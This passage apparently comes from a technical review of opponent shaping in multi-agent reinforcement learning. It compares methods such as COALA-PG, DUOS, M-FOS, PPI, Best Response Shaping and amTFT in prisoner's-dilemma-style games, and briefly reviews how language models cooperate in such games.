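Meulemans and colleagues tested this with lifetimes of 20 episodes, each with 10 rounds, and batches of 16 games. COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners rarely defected at first, then exploited the learners towards the end, as in the three-phase plan above. Agents with the same network but the M-FOS update defected from the beginning and earned less. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' results in the IPD, because their method calculated returns exactly and had no batch of sampled games to account for.

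With exact gradients and memory-one policies, learning-aware agents also learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out almost always defecting. The resulting policies were close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. These agents kept the same policy throughout each lifetime, so an agent doesn't have to change its behaviour over time to teach a naive learner to cooperate.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reimplemented COALA-PG, which has no released code. The reimplementation learned to exploit naive learners faster than the original did. It did not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues had found between COALA-PG agents trained in a pool with naive learners. There is therefore stronger evidence that COALA-PG agents learn to exploit naive learners than that they learn to cooperate with each other.

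### Cleaning a shared river

Meulemans and colleagues also used a game called CleanUp-lite, in which cooperation takes a series of moves. Two agents share a 5 × 4 grid with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning, but dirt in the river slows or stops apple growth. When the river is clean, a new apple appears at every step as long as there is room. One patch of dirt reduces the chance to 2/3, two reduce it to 1/3, and three stop growth. New dirt appears with probability 0.35 at each step. An agent can also "zap" a nearby rival, which usually freezes it for five steps.

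Each agent earns more if the other does the cleaning. Against naive agents, COALA-PG earned more than the other methods did. The naive agents learned to zap less and cleaned more than the COALA-PG agent, although the work was split more evenly than with the other methods. They were exploited, but they still earned more than they did with agents trained by those methods, whereas M-FOS's naive opponents in the IPD did worse than under mutual defection.

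Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents against a mixture of naive agents and one another. When paired with each other, the COALA-PG agents cooperated. They earned more, shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped less than agents trained by other methods. They also zapped less than COALA-PG agents did with naive partners, which the researchers take as a sign that the paired agents were shaping each other. That comparison is hard to interpret because the training also differed in other ways. Lifetimes lasted 5 episodes in the mixed training and 100 in the other, the optimisers differed, and the naive agents in the mixed training started as copies of the COALA-PG agents because beginners would have learned too slowly.

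Each CleanUp-lite result rests on five training runs. The differences between methods were consistent, but this is one small game.

### DUOS: learning the update rule itself

In SHAPER and COALA-PG, a single network both plays the game and determines how to adapt. The preprint *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* introduces DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), which splits these tasks between two networks. An inner network plays, and a meta-network determines how the inner network's policy changes after each match.

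| Method | What the agent observes | What it outputs | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS (in the IPD) | Both agents' policies | Its next policy | PPO or a genetic algorithm |
| SHAPER | Its own record of play over the lifetime | Its next move | Evolution strategies |
| COALA-PG | Its own record of play over the lifetime | Its next move | Policy gradient that accounts for the opponent's batch |
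| DUOS | Its own last match, policy and payoffs, plus a memory of earlier matches | A change to its policy | Policy gradient on the changes |

A match lasts 20 rounds. Afterwards, the meta-network receives a few numbers for each of the five situations in a memory-one policy:

- how often the situation came up
- how often the opponent cooperated in it
- how likely DUOS itself was to cooperate
- DUOS's average reward

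It also has access to DUOS's own payoffs, but not to the opponent's policy, learning rule or rewards. For each situation, it outputs a change between −1 and 1 in the log-odds of cooperating. A change of 1 would raise the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to about 0.73.

The meta-network stays fixed during play, and the inner network starts each lifetime with a random policy, so any skill DUOS shows must come from the learned rule. The rule also can't depend on how the moves are labeled, because the researchers apply it to two versions of each match, one with the labels swapped, and average the results.

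To train the meta-network, the researchers add random noise to its proposed changes and play four lifetimes from the same starting policies. They then reinforce the changes that led to higher later returns than those in the other three lifetimes. They calculate these returns from both agents' actual policies, so training requires information that DUOS lacks in play.

During the first 800 training steps, 40% of the weight goes to self-play, 40% to naive learners and 20% to fixed players. Half of the fixed players almost always cooperate, and the other half almost always defect. Training then continues for six rounds of 200 steps each, and before each round the researchers train a new opponent to exploit the current rule. The mix in these rounds is 30% self-play, 25% naive learners, 30% exploiters and 15% other strategies, including tit-for-tat and Pavlov. The extra rounds made DUOS clearly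 harder to exploit in matching pennies, but the change in the IPD was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Teaching a learner to cooperate, then defecting

The researchers tested DUOS in an IPD that pays 5 to a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator. Each lifetime lasted 50 matches, and the naive learner took larger steps than any in DUOS's training.

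Both players cooperated about half the time at first. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS earned an average of 3.96 per round and the learner earned 0.90, less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

The researchers then replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's policy from match 50 held fixed from the start. Against this policy, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS's average over the lifetime fell to 1.42. DUOS's final policy exploits a learner that already cooperates but doesn't lead it to cooperate in the first place, so the learner must have learned to cooperate from the policies DUOS used earlier.

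This is good evidence that DUOS shapes its opponent. It doesn't show that shaping requires a changing policy, because the test used only the final policy, which mostly defects. A fixed policy that reciprocated more might also have taught the learner to cooperate, as the fixed extortion policies in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments did.

DUOS did not learn to shape the other agent's learning in the Coin Game. That game has too many situations for a separate policy change in each, so the researchers used a simpler rule that multiplies an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. After training, the multiplier was always about 1, which makes DUOS an ordinary policy-gradient learner. The researchers suspect that this kind of rule is too limited for shaping.

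### Why copies of DUOS cooperate

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from separate training runs behaved similarly, so the cooperation doesn't depend on a convention specific to one run. The same rule exploits a naive learner and cooperates with a copy, although it gets no direct information about which one it is playing.

This cooperation seems to come from the shared training reward rather than from two self-interested agents learning to cooperate. In self-play, the researchers credit each copy with the average of the two copies' returns, which removes the dilemma from this part of training, as in the earlier self-play example. With these payoffs, defecting against a cooperator lowers the average from 3 to 2.5, and cooperating with a defector raises it from 1 to 2.5.

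The researchers justify shared credit for a variant trained only in self-play by arguing that both copies run the same rule in a symmetric game, so raising their average return also raises each copy's expected return. This self-play objective, which they call a "common-interest objective", is a sound way to find the rule that does best if everyone uses it. But a self-interested agent needs the rule that does best given the rules that others already use.

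That variant's results support the simpler explanation. It never played against naive learners, fixed players or exploiters, yet its copies reached full cooperation in the IPD within about ten matches, so shared credit was enough to produce cooperation without any practice in shaping a naive learner. The 93.4% figure is good evidence that the rule works well with copies of itself, but not of what pure self-interest would produce.

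M-FOS gives better evidence on that question, because each of its two agents trained on its own reward. In the IPD they averaged −1.01 per round with each other, close to full cooperation, and most of their final policies resembled tit-for-tat. They had trained with naive learners at first and gradually shifted to training with each other. The Coin Game result is less certain. Lu and colleagues report a score of 20.6 for two M-FOS agents, but the DUOS researchers later ran the M-FOS code three times and got 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4.

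### Simultaneous learning at the outer level

Meta-learning solves the problem of simultaneous learning when only one of the two agents is a meta-learner. The naive opponent's learning rule is fixed, so the meta-learner can study it over as many lifetimes as it needs. This requires restarting the opponent for each lifetime. M-FOS's self-play training in the IPD took about 2.8 million lifetimes when the DUOS researchers repeated it. Restarting an opponent that often is possible in a simulator, but not in real settings such as competition between companies.

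When both agents are meta-learners, they are again learning at the same time, now at the outer level. Each agent's meta-policy changes between lifetimes, so neither faces a fixed f. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that training two M-FOS agents against each other amounts to independent learning in a general-sum game, and that the results are unstable and depend heavily on the starting point. The problem of choosing among equilibria also returns, because mutual defection can still be an equilibrium between agents that plan over whole lifetimes.

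One benefit of moving the problem to the meta-level is that meta-learners avoid the endless regress of higher-order LOLA. They learn from the results of play, so they don't need to calculate the other agent's update.

But two meta-learners may also lose the information that made shaping possible. Each updates its parameters only after a lifetime ends, so neither sees the other take gradient steps within it. In the exact-gradient experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, groups of only learning-aware agents failed to escape mutual defection. These agents never observe that reciprocating can teach a partner to cooperate, which agents that also train with naive learners see in every lifetime.

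## Choosing the training opponents: mixed pools and curricula

Learning-aware agents that train only with each other end up defecting, but agents with the same learning rule learn to cooperate when naive learners join the training pool. An agent's update averages the gains available against each opponent in its pool, so changing the pool can shift the update from defection towards cooperation.

### What each opponent adds to the gradient

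In the exact-gradient experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, each learning-aware agent follows the gradient of a weighted average:

*w* · S(θ¹) + (1 − *w*) · V¹(θ¹, θ²).

S(θ¹) is the agent's total return over a naive learner's lifetime, including the effect of its behaviour on what the learner does later. V¹(θ¹, θ²) is its return against another learning-aware agent's current policy, which it treats as fixed. The weight *w* is the share of naive learners in the pool.

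Removing the naive learners sets *w* to 0, which removes the only term that makes these agents learning-aware. The remaining second term is what an independent learner maximises. This helps explain why groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection across 32 training runs.

If *w* is 1, the agents learn extortion. Near mutual defection, the gradient of S points towards reciprocating, because a naive learner starts to cooperate only if its cooperation is rewarded. Once the learner cooperates, the same gradient points towards reciprocating as little as possible.

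### How two extorters come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues then took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other. Both became cooperative. In this phase the agents follow the same gradient as independent learners, which usually leads to defection, so the different outcome must come from where the agents start.

A hand calculation with the extortion strategy from the first section shows how this can happen. That strategy cooperates with probability *p* = 0.8 after the other player cooperates and never (*q* = 0) after the other player defects. Two players using it soon stop cooperating and average −2 each with Foerster's payoffs. But each player's reciprocity is 0.8, above the threshold of 1/2, so their gradients both point towards cooperation.

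For identical learners, (1 − *p*)² + *q*² stays constant, here at 0.04. Both probabilities rise until *p* reaches 1 and *q* reaches 0.2. The two agents then always cooperate and average −1 each, but would still punish a defection 80% of the time. Random starting policies rarely reciprocate enough to reach this outcome, but an extorter has to reciprocate, or its partner would have no reason to cooperate.

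The same calculation suggests that greed can hinder cooperation. If both agents start at *p* = 0.6, their reciprocity falls to 1/2 before they reach full cooperation. The gradient vanishes there, and they cooperate in only about 24% of rounds.

### Why mutual defection stops being an equilibrium

When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against both naive learners and each other from the start, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Playing naive learners moved them out of defection and towards extortion, and playing each other then moved them from extortion towards cooperation.

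Even agents that start out defecting can escape mutual defection in such a group. Suppose two learning-aware agents always defect. They never see each other cooperate, so their games together provide no information about how to respond to cooperation. A naive learner sometimes cooperates, and an agent that occasionally cooperates in return teaches it to cooperate more often. The gradient therefore raises the agent's probability of cooperating after a round in which it defected and its opponent cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues checked numerically that this is the only probability that changes at first, and that it changes for any *w* above zero.

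They also ran this case, starting both agents at a cooperation probability of about 1% in every situation. The agents quickly learned to shape naive learners but took longer to cooperate in the first round of a game, because opening with cooperation doesn't help shape a naive learner and is only worthwhile against a partner that reciprocates. Once both agents reciprocated, first-round cooperation rose and the pair moved abruptly to full cooperation.

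Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Agents that started with it kept cooperating fully with each other, but they moved to a slightly different policy that got naive learners to cooperate sooner. Each agent now looks for the best reply to a population that includes naive learners. Without the naive learners, mutual defection would be an equilibrium again.

The evidence is weaker when agents have to learn from sampled play. The test in that version of the IPD had only five runs. The pool contained four learning-aware agents and ten naive ones, and 75% of a learning-aware agent's opponents were naive. Agents trained with COALA-PG in this pool cooperated with each other, but they defected when the pool had no naive agents.

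Even with a suitable pool of opponents, training against naive learners leads an agent to reciprocate only if its learning rule gives enough weight to how its moves affect their later behaviour. The M-FOS update gives this effect too little weight, and agents that used it with the same mixture of opponents all defected as a result.

### M-FOS's curriculum

A curriculum changes the opponents over time instead of keeping the same mix throughout. Lu and colleagues used one to train M-FOS agents in the IPD. They lowered λ, the probability of meeting a naive learner, from 1 to 0, so the agents played only naive learners at first and only each other by the end. They lowered λ slowly enough for the agents to keep playing almost optimally against the current mixture.

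Lu and colleagues adopted the schedule because training M-FOS agents against each other from the start was unstable. They took the idea from the "tracing procedure" of game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In that procedure, players begin with a shared belief about how a rational player would act, then repeatedly adjust their strategies to each other until they settle on one equilibrium. For M-FOS, the shared starting point is a good reply to naive learners.

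This explains how the schedule selects an equilibrium but not why the equilibrium should be cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the early opponents teach M-FOS to extort, so when M-FOS agents begin to meet each other, each already gives the other a reason to cooperate. If the order were reversed, the agents would start with each other and have no reason to reciprocate.

The explanation is plausible, but Meulemans and colleagues tested it on their own memory-one agents, which switched opponents all at once, whereas M-FOS changes its policy between episodes and met its new opponents gradually. Cooperation may also last longer with a mixed pool, where agents keep earning reward for responding to defection, than with a curriculum that ends in pure self-play, where they no longer do. LOQA agents became worse at retaliating during long training for a similar reason.

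### Learning about the opponent within one game

Both approaches need naive learners that the designer restarts for every training lifetime. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) replaces these learners with players that never learn. The learning agents themselves do the adapting that the naive learners did.

Their agents use sequence models, networks that read the whole record of a game so far. Like SHAPER's memory, this record lets an agent adapt to its opponent within a game while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training then changes the parameters across games.

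Each game lasts 100 rounds, with Foerster's payoffs raised by 2, so mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against memory-one players with randomly drawn probabilities. The agent gets no label identifying which kind of opponent it faces.

Such a pool makes adaptation valuable because the agent should treat different opponents in opposite ways. Suppose one opponent plays tit-for-tat and another cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. Always cooperating earns 1 per round against tit-for-tat and 0 against the other opponent, while always defecting earns about 0 against tit-for-tat and 1 against the other. An agent that can't tell them apart at the start does best by observing how its opponent responds and adjusting its play accordingly.

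In most games against this pool, the agent should learn to defect. Without discounting, cooperation gives it a higher payoff than defection only if the opponent's reciprocity is above 1/2. Among random opponents that respond only to the agent's last move, just 12.5% are that reciprocal.

### Two learning methods

Weis and colleagues tested two learning methods. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method that compares the rewards following a move with a learned estimate of the expected return. Each A2C agent is an independent learner.

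The other method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a model to predict the next observation, move and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the model to simulate 15 rounds of play after each option. It then chooses move *a* after history *h* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*a* | *h*) · exp(β · Q(*h*, *a*)),

where *p* is the model's prediction of the agent's own usual behaviour, Q is the average return in the simulations, and β is 0.01. If cooperating leads to 10 more points than defecting, the odds of cooperating rise by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1. The agent therefore changes its behaviour only slightly at each step. After collecting 20,000 games, it retrains the model on all the games so far, which makes the improved behaviour part of what the model predicts. Training repeats this for 30 phases, starting from a model pretrained on games between random memory-one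 players.

Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has stable points at which no small change to an agent's model would improve its predictions of the play that the agents' models produce. The proof doesn't establish whether agents cooperate at those points, so it doesn't explain the cooperation.

### Removing the pool or revealing the opponent

With both methods, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other across 10 training runs. Two changes brought defection back.

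| Training condition | Opponents | What the agent knows about its opponent | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | Half learning agents, half random memory-one players | Only the moves so far | Cooperation |
| No pool | Learning agents only | Only the moves so far | Defection |
| Opponent revealed | Half learning agents, half random memory-one players | The memory-one player's probabilities, or that it faces a learning agent | Defection |

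The results without the pool are easiest to interpret for A2C, because removing the memory-one opponents was the only change. For PPI, Weis and colleagues also replaced the pretraining data with games of purely random moves, so either change could have caused the defection.

Telling agents which opponent they face leaves the pool just as diverse, so diversity alone can't explain the cooperation. Weis and colleagues argue that cooperation also depends on agents having to work out whom they face. An agent that is given a memory-one player's probabilities can respond well from the first round, so it doesn't need to learn to adapt during a game.

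Another explanation is that the label splits one learning problem into two. An agent that knows it faces another learning agent can learn separate behaviour for those games. The memory-one players then have little influence on that behaviour, and the two learning agents learn much as independent learners would with no pool. Without labels, the agent has to start every game in the same way and can change its behaviour only in response to its opponent's moves.

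These explanations could be tested by giving the agent a label that reveals only whether its opponent is a learning agent. The agent would still have to work out how each memory-one player behaves, so it would still learn to adapt within a game. Cooperation between the learning agents would support the explanation based on adaptation, while defection would suggest that the behaviour has to be shared across both kinds of opponent. Neither ablation includes this test, which matters outside the laboratory because real agents may recognise their partners by name or reputation.

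### Building cooperation in stages

Weis and colleagues also built up the proposed mechanism one step at a time, mainly with PPI.

They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players and then tested it against particular fixed strategies. The agent moved towards the best response to each strategy during the game. They then froze its parameters, so that it could still adapt within a game but not learn across games, and trained a new agent against it.

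The new agent learned extortion. It made cooperation worthwhile for the frozen agent but kept the larger share of the reward. The frozen agent is vulnerable in the same way as naive learners, except that it changes its behaviour within 100 rounds instead of through parameter updates.

The extorting PPI agent averaged about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the 1 it could have earned from mutual cooperation. An A2C agent in the same experiment averaged about 1.25 against a frozen A2C agent. With these payoffs, the extortion strategy in the first section earns 1.2 against a partner that always cooperates, so the A2C agent's score is consistent with successful extortion. But the agent behaved irregularly, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a more complicated way to exploit its particular opponent.

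In the last stage, two agents that had learned to extort played each other. Each agent's behaviour led the other to cooperate more within each game. Parameter updates then reinforced the increase in cooperation, and the PPI pairs became cooperative over 10 runs.

A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some of the five runs later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The absence of the mixed pool may also have contributed, because the pairs no longer met memory-one players that would reward them for adapting. A2C agents learned to cooperate in the full mixed pool, which fits this explanation, but the two experiments also used different training settings.

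In the full pool, all these pressures act at once. Partway through training, both A2C and PPI agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later in the same game. They mostly defected against memory-one players that didn't resemble tit-for-tat. The attempts at extortion appeared before the agents had settled on cooperation, which supports the proposed sequence.

### How decentralized is this training?

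Weis and colleagues conclude that "standard decentralized reinforcement learning", combined with diverse opponents, can produce cooperation. The description is accurate for the update rule, because each A2C agent maximises only its own reward, without access to the other's parameters or assumptions about how the other learns. Training also doesn't require restarting a learning opponent for every training lifetime.

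But someone still has to design these agents' training conditions. In this experiment, the researchers chose the random memory-one players, assigned them half of the games, withheld the opponent's identity, and trained both learning agents under these conditions. If two companies trained their agents separately, each could add simulated players to its own pool, but neither could ensure that the other did the same.

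An agent might even do worse if it is the only one trained this way. In the staged experiments, an agent that adapted to its opponent within a game could be extorted by one trained to exploit this. Mutual cooperation appeared when both agents could extort and both could be extorted. A self-interested developer therefore needs some reason to expect the other side to train similarly.

Cooperation was also easier to sustain in this setting than it would be among perfectly rational players. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when players know which round is last. Weis and colleagues argue that their small networks behave much as they would in an endless game. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

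The A2C results also come from the best-performing settings in a search over learning rates and other options. This is normal practice, but the experiments therefore show that A2C can learn to cooperate in such a pool and don't show how often it would with untuned settings. All the evidence comes from one two-player game with two possible moves.

### Training against a best responder

A training opponent can also be adaptable from the start. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent that tries to make the best reply to the agent's current policy. The method is meant to address a weakness in LOLA and POLA, which account for only a few of the opponent's updates and may therefore be exploitable by an opponent that learns for longer.

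In the Coin Game, the detective is a neural network that learns from games against many earlier versions of the agent, with small random changes to their parameters. It predicts how the current agent will respond to each possible move by simulating short continuations of the game. The agent then makes its rewarding moves more likely, as in an ordinary policy gradient, and also changes its behaviour so that the detective chooses moves that benefit the agent.

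An agent trained only against a detective learns to exploit the fact that its opponent always yields. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore add self-play. They show the effect of self-play in a six-round IPD with Foerster's payoffs and no discounting, where they find the detective's best reply by searching all its possible moves. The agent learned tit-for-tat with self-play, but without it learned "cynic tit-for-tat", which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

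The total payoffs over six rounds, calculated by hand, show why.

| Agent's policy | Agent's total against a best responder | Best responder's total | Each player's total against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −5 | −6 |
| Cynic tit-for-tat | −7 | −7 | −12 |

Against either policy, the best responder cooperates for five rounds, then defects in the last, when the agent can no longer retaliate. Opening with a defection therefore gains the agent 1 point and reduces its opponent's score by 2. But two agents that both open with a defection never stop defecting, so self-play strongly favours a cooperative opening.

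Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in symmetric games, the self-play update in Best Response Shaping is equivalent to training both copies of the agent on their combined reward. This removes the dilemma from that part of training, as DUOS's shared credit does. In the mixed pools of Meulemans and Weis, an opponent that pursues only its own reward pushes agents from extortion towards cooperation. Best Response Shaping therefore gives weaker evidence than these pools that self-interest alone can lead to cooperation, even though its agents cooperate well.

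In the Coin Game, the results were as follows.

| Agent | Reward per step against a copy | Reward per step against an agent that takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always cooperates | 0.34 | −0.31 |

Best Response Shaping agents cooperated almost perfectly with copies of themselves, while POLA agents retaliated more strongly against the greedy agent. Aghajohari and colleagues also tested both against Monte Carlo tree search, which approximates a best responder by simulating many possible continuations before each move. It cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents but sometimes defected against POLA agents because that earned it more. The results come from three training runs of Best Response Shaping and six of POLA.

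In this game, removing self-play changed the outcome far more than reducing the variety of agents that the detective learned from. Without self-play, the agents became extortionate and failed to cooperate with their copies. When the detective trained only against the current agent, without earlier versions or random changes, performance varied more but stayed close to that of the full method.

### Variety, richer games and more players

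Greater variety has a clearer benefit when the problem is coordination. *PopGen* (2026) uses eight training partners in the cooking game Overcooked and varies how many of them are distinct, with copies making up the rest. Agents that trained with more distinct partners worked better with new partners, and adding the fourth distinct partner improved performance by 34%. But cooks in Overcooked share a goal, so agents learn from the extra partners to cope with different habits and don't learn to resist a temptation to defect.

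Agents in CleanUp-lite are tempted to defect, but the COALA-PG agents of Meulemans and colleagues cooperated there after training in a mixed pool. The pool had three learning-aware agents and three naive ones, and only two agents played at a time. This is some evidence that mixed training can work when cooperation takes a series of moves, but the experiment used naive learners and a specialised update rule, so it doesn't test the simpler method of Weis and colleagues.

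More players in the same game would add another difficulty. In the two-player IPD, an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the player who defected, but in a shared river, an agent that stops cleaning also punishes everyone still cleaning, who may then stop too. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest their method could treat all the other players as one combined detective, but did not test this.

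## Pretraining before the agents meet

Before an agent meets its first partner, pretraining can give it policies, a model of how opponents behave, or habits learned from human text. How much of the later cooperation pretraining explains depends on what the agent learned from it. If a designer trained a cooperative policy in advance, the cooperation came from the designer, but an agent that has only practised predicting random players still has to learn to cooperate.

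### Two policies and a rule for switching

Tit-for-tat is hard to write down for the Coin Game because no single step means "cooperate" or "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, deal with this by running self-play twice before the game starts. In one run, both players receive the sum of the two rewards, which produces a cooperative policy. In the other, each player receives only its own reward, which produces a defecting policy. The finished agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), then plays a single game with an unknown partner, switching between the two policies without learning anything further.

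The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves it calculates a debit,

D = Q²(*s*, *a*) − Q²(*s*, *a*ᶜ),

where *a* is the move the partner made, *a*ᶜ is the move the cooperative policy would have made in its place, and Q² is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from then on. In the experiments, the agent estimates this difference by simulating many continuations of the game from each move. It adds up the debits, and when the total passes a threshold it plays the defecting policy for *k* rounds. It chooses *k* so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, with α above 1. Then it clears the total and cooperates again.

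A hand calculation for Foerster's IPD illustrates the rule. Compared with mutual cooperation, a lone defection raises the partner's payoff by 1, and each round of mutual defection lowers it by 1. With a threshold of zero and α = 1.5, the punishment lasts two rounds. A partner that always defects therefore receives 0, −2 and −2 in a repeating cycle, an average of −1.33, compared with −1 if it had cooperated. The amTFT agent averages −2.33 against this partner, slightly worse than the −2 it would get from constant defection, because it cooperates again after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit this loss.

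During a punishment, an amTFT agent ignores what its partner does and returns to cooperation on schedule. In this respect it is closer to Pavlov than to tit-for-tat, which would wait for the partner to cooperate first.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in the Coin Game and in a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. The best joint plan in this Pong is never to score, and agents trained by self-play on summed rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Agents trained by self-play on separate rewards played Pong competitively and took every coin in the Coin Game. The table gives the Coin Game results. The third column compares each strategy's score against a defector with a defector's score against a defector. The last column shows how much more a partner scores by always cooperating with the strategy than by always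 defecting.

| Strategy | Score against a copy | Loss to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT makes cooperation the more profitable choice for its partner. The same was true in Pong, by a smaller margin.

The grim-trigger agent has the same two policies, but it defects forever once the partner's move differs from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two cooperators can take different routes to the same coin, so this agent soon treats a harmless partner as a defector. Using the debit avoids this mistake because it measures what the partner gained, which is zero for a harmless detour.

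Lerer and Peysakhovich also held the amTFT agent fixed in the Coin Game and trained a new, selfish learner against it. This learner came to cooperate, while learners that faced a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector learned to take every coin. Both players earned more with amTFT than two greedy agents do, so a developer who cares only about its own agent's score could have a reason to use it. The researchers tried the same test in Pong, but their learning algorithm was unstable with the long planning horizon that the punishment requires.

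The selfish learner in this experiment came to cooperate through ordinary learning, as McAvoy's selfish agents did when they had a suitable partner. The teacher's cooperative policy instead came from training on summed rewards, which remove the dilemma, and its retaliation followed a rule that the researchers wrote. They had good reason to write one because, as they point out, self-play may never find a reciprocal policy.

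### Why the learners in CleanUp-lite had a head start

Pretrained policies had a smaller role in CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game of Meulemans and colleagues. A naive agent that started with a random policy would first have to learn to reach the apples and the dirt. In the mixed training pool, its lifetime lasts five episodes of 64 steps and it updates once after each, so only four updates can affect its play, far too few for it to become competent.

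The researchers therefore replaced the naive agents' starting policies at every training iteration with copies of the current learning-aware agents' policies. They could do this because both kinds of agent use the same network design. When a naive agent's lifetime ended, they discarded what it had learned. When they trained learning-aware agents only against naive ones, they used longer lifetimes and started the naive agents from a fixed set of policies.

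Because the practice opponents are copies of the learning-aware agents, they become more cooperative as those agents do. This weakens the experiment as a test of how agents would shape an unskilled stranger. But the learning-aware agents began with standard random parameters, so any cooperation in the copies was learned within the group.

### A model of random opponents

PPI, the model-based method of Weis and colleagues, first trains a sequence model to make predictions, using 200,000 recorded games of 100 rounds each. All the games are between memory-one players with randomly drawn probabilities.

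The model learns from these games that opponents differ and that early moves reveal how an opponent will respond later. The games don't favour cooperation, because the random players cooperate half the time on average in every situation, so their average reciprocity is zero. The recorded games also determine how the agent first behaves, because PPI chooses moves by slightly adjusting the model's prediction of the agent's play.

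PPI keeps using its pretraining data throughout training. At the start of each phase, it resets the model's parameters, then retrains the model on a dataset that still includes the original 200,000 games between random players. Each phase adds only 20,000 games, so the original ones make up half the data in the eleventh phase and still about a quarter in the thirtieth and last.

The A2C agents suggest that pretraining isn't necessary for cooperation. The appendix describes no pretraining for them, and a caption describes the A2C agent that learned to exploit a fixed opponent as "randomly initialized". The A2C agents learned from rewards alone and still came to cooperate in the mixed pool. Pretraining may have made PPI faster or steadier, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the pool.

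### Habits from human text

Language models start with much more than a model of random players. Their training text includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and many examples of people cooperating and falling out, and developers then train them further to be helpful. Even so, how much they cooperate varies greatly.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven providers. Each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against every other model and a set of fixed strategies. The models could see all previous moves, and the two options had neutral labels. All the models had the same prompt, but the least cooperative one cooperated in 1.5% of its moves and the most cooperative in 71.5%. Their scores in coordination games differed much less.

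Cooperation rates are far higher in other tests. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80, and had models choose moves without written reasoning. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every history length. In another dilemma, Llama-4-Scout followed no obvious strategy. It always cooperated with no history, almost never with one or two rounds, 99.3% of the time with three, and never with five. With 80 rounds, its average was 66.6% with a standard deviation of 46.9, which is consistent with three runs in which it cooperated throughout two and hardly at all in the third.

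Wording alone can produce differences this large. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one feature of the prompt at a time while keeping the structure of the game. When the moves were named Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100%, even when the payoffs changed. When the moves were named Circle and Square, all four models mixed them erratically. A model with eight billion parameters usually stayed close to mutual defection, but that too depended on the prompt's framing, not the payoffs.

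A habit tied to a word can't reliably sustain a cooperative equilibrium, because it disappears when someone renames the moves. A high rate of cooperation between two models with such a habit also doesn't show how either would respond to a defector. Piche and colleagues also cite *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models remain fragile in coordination games and in reasoning about a partner's beliefs.

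### What ordinary training does to the habits

Ordinary reinforcement learning removes the initial cooperation. It drove Piche and colleagues' models to greedy play in all three games. In the IPD, every model started with average rewards above the greedy level, even when the moves had neutral labels, and then drifted down to it. In the two bargaining games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play.

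Trust-and-Split, one of the bargaining games, shows that a small temptation can be enough to undermine cooperation. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. The pair does best when both report their hands truthfully and all the coins go to the player who values them more.

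The following averages, calculated manually, assume that each player reports their hand truthfully and has the winning hand half the time. A cooperator asks for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one, while a greedy player always asks for ten.

| Average payoff to the player | Other cooperates | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50 | 25 |
| Player is greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

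Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2.5 and raises the other's by 25. Without discounting, cooperation would therefore benefit a player whenever reciprocity exceeded 1/10, compared with 1/2 in Foerster's game. Even so, the agents learned to tell each other the truth about their hands and then ask for everything. Either their early cooperation was barely reciprocal, or the later benefit was too faint to influence learning.

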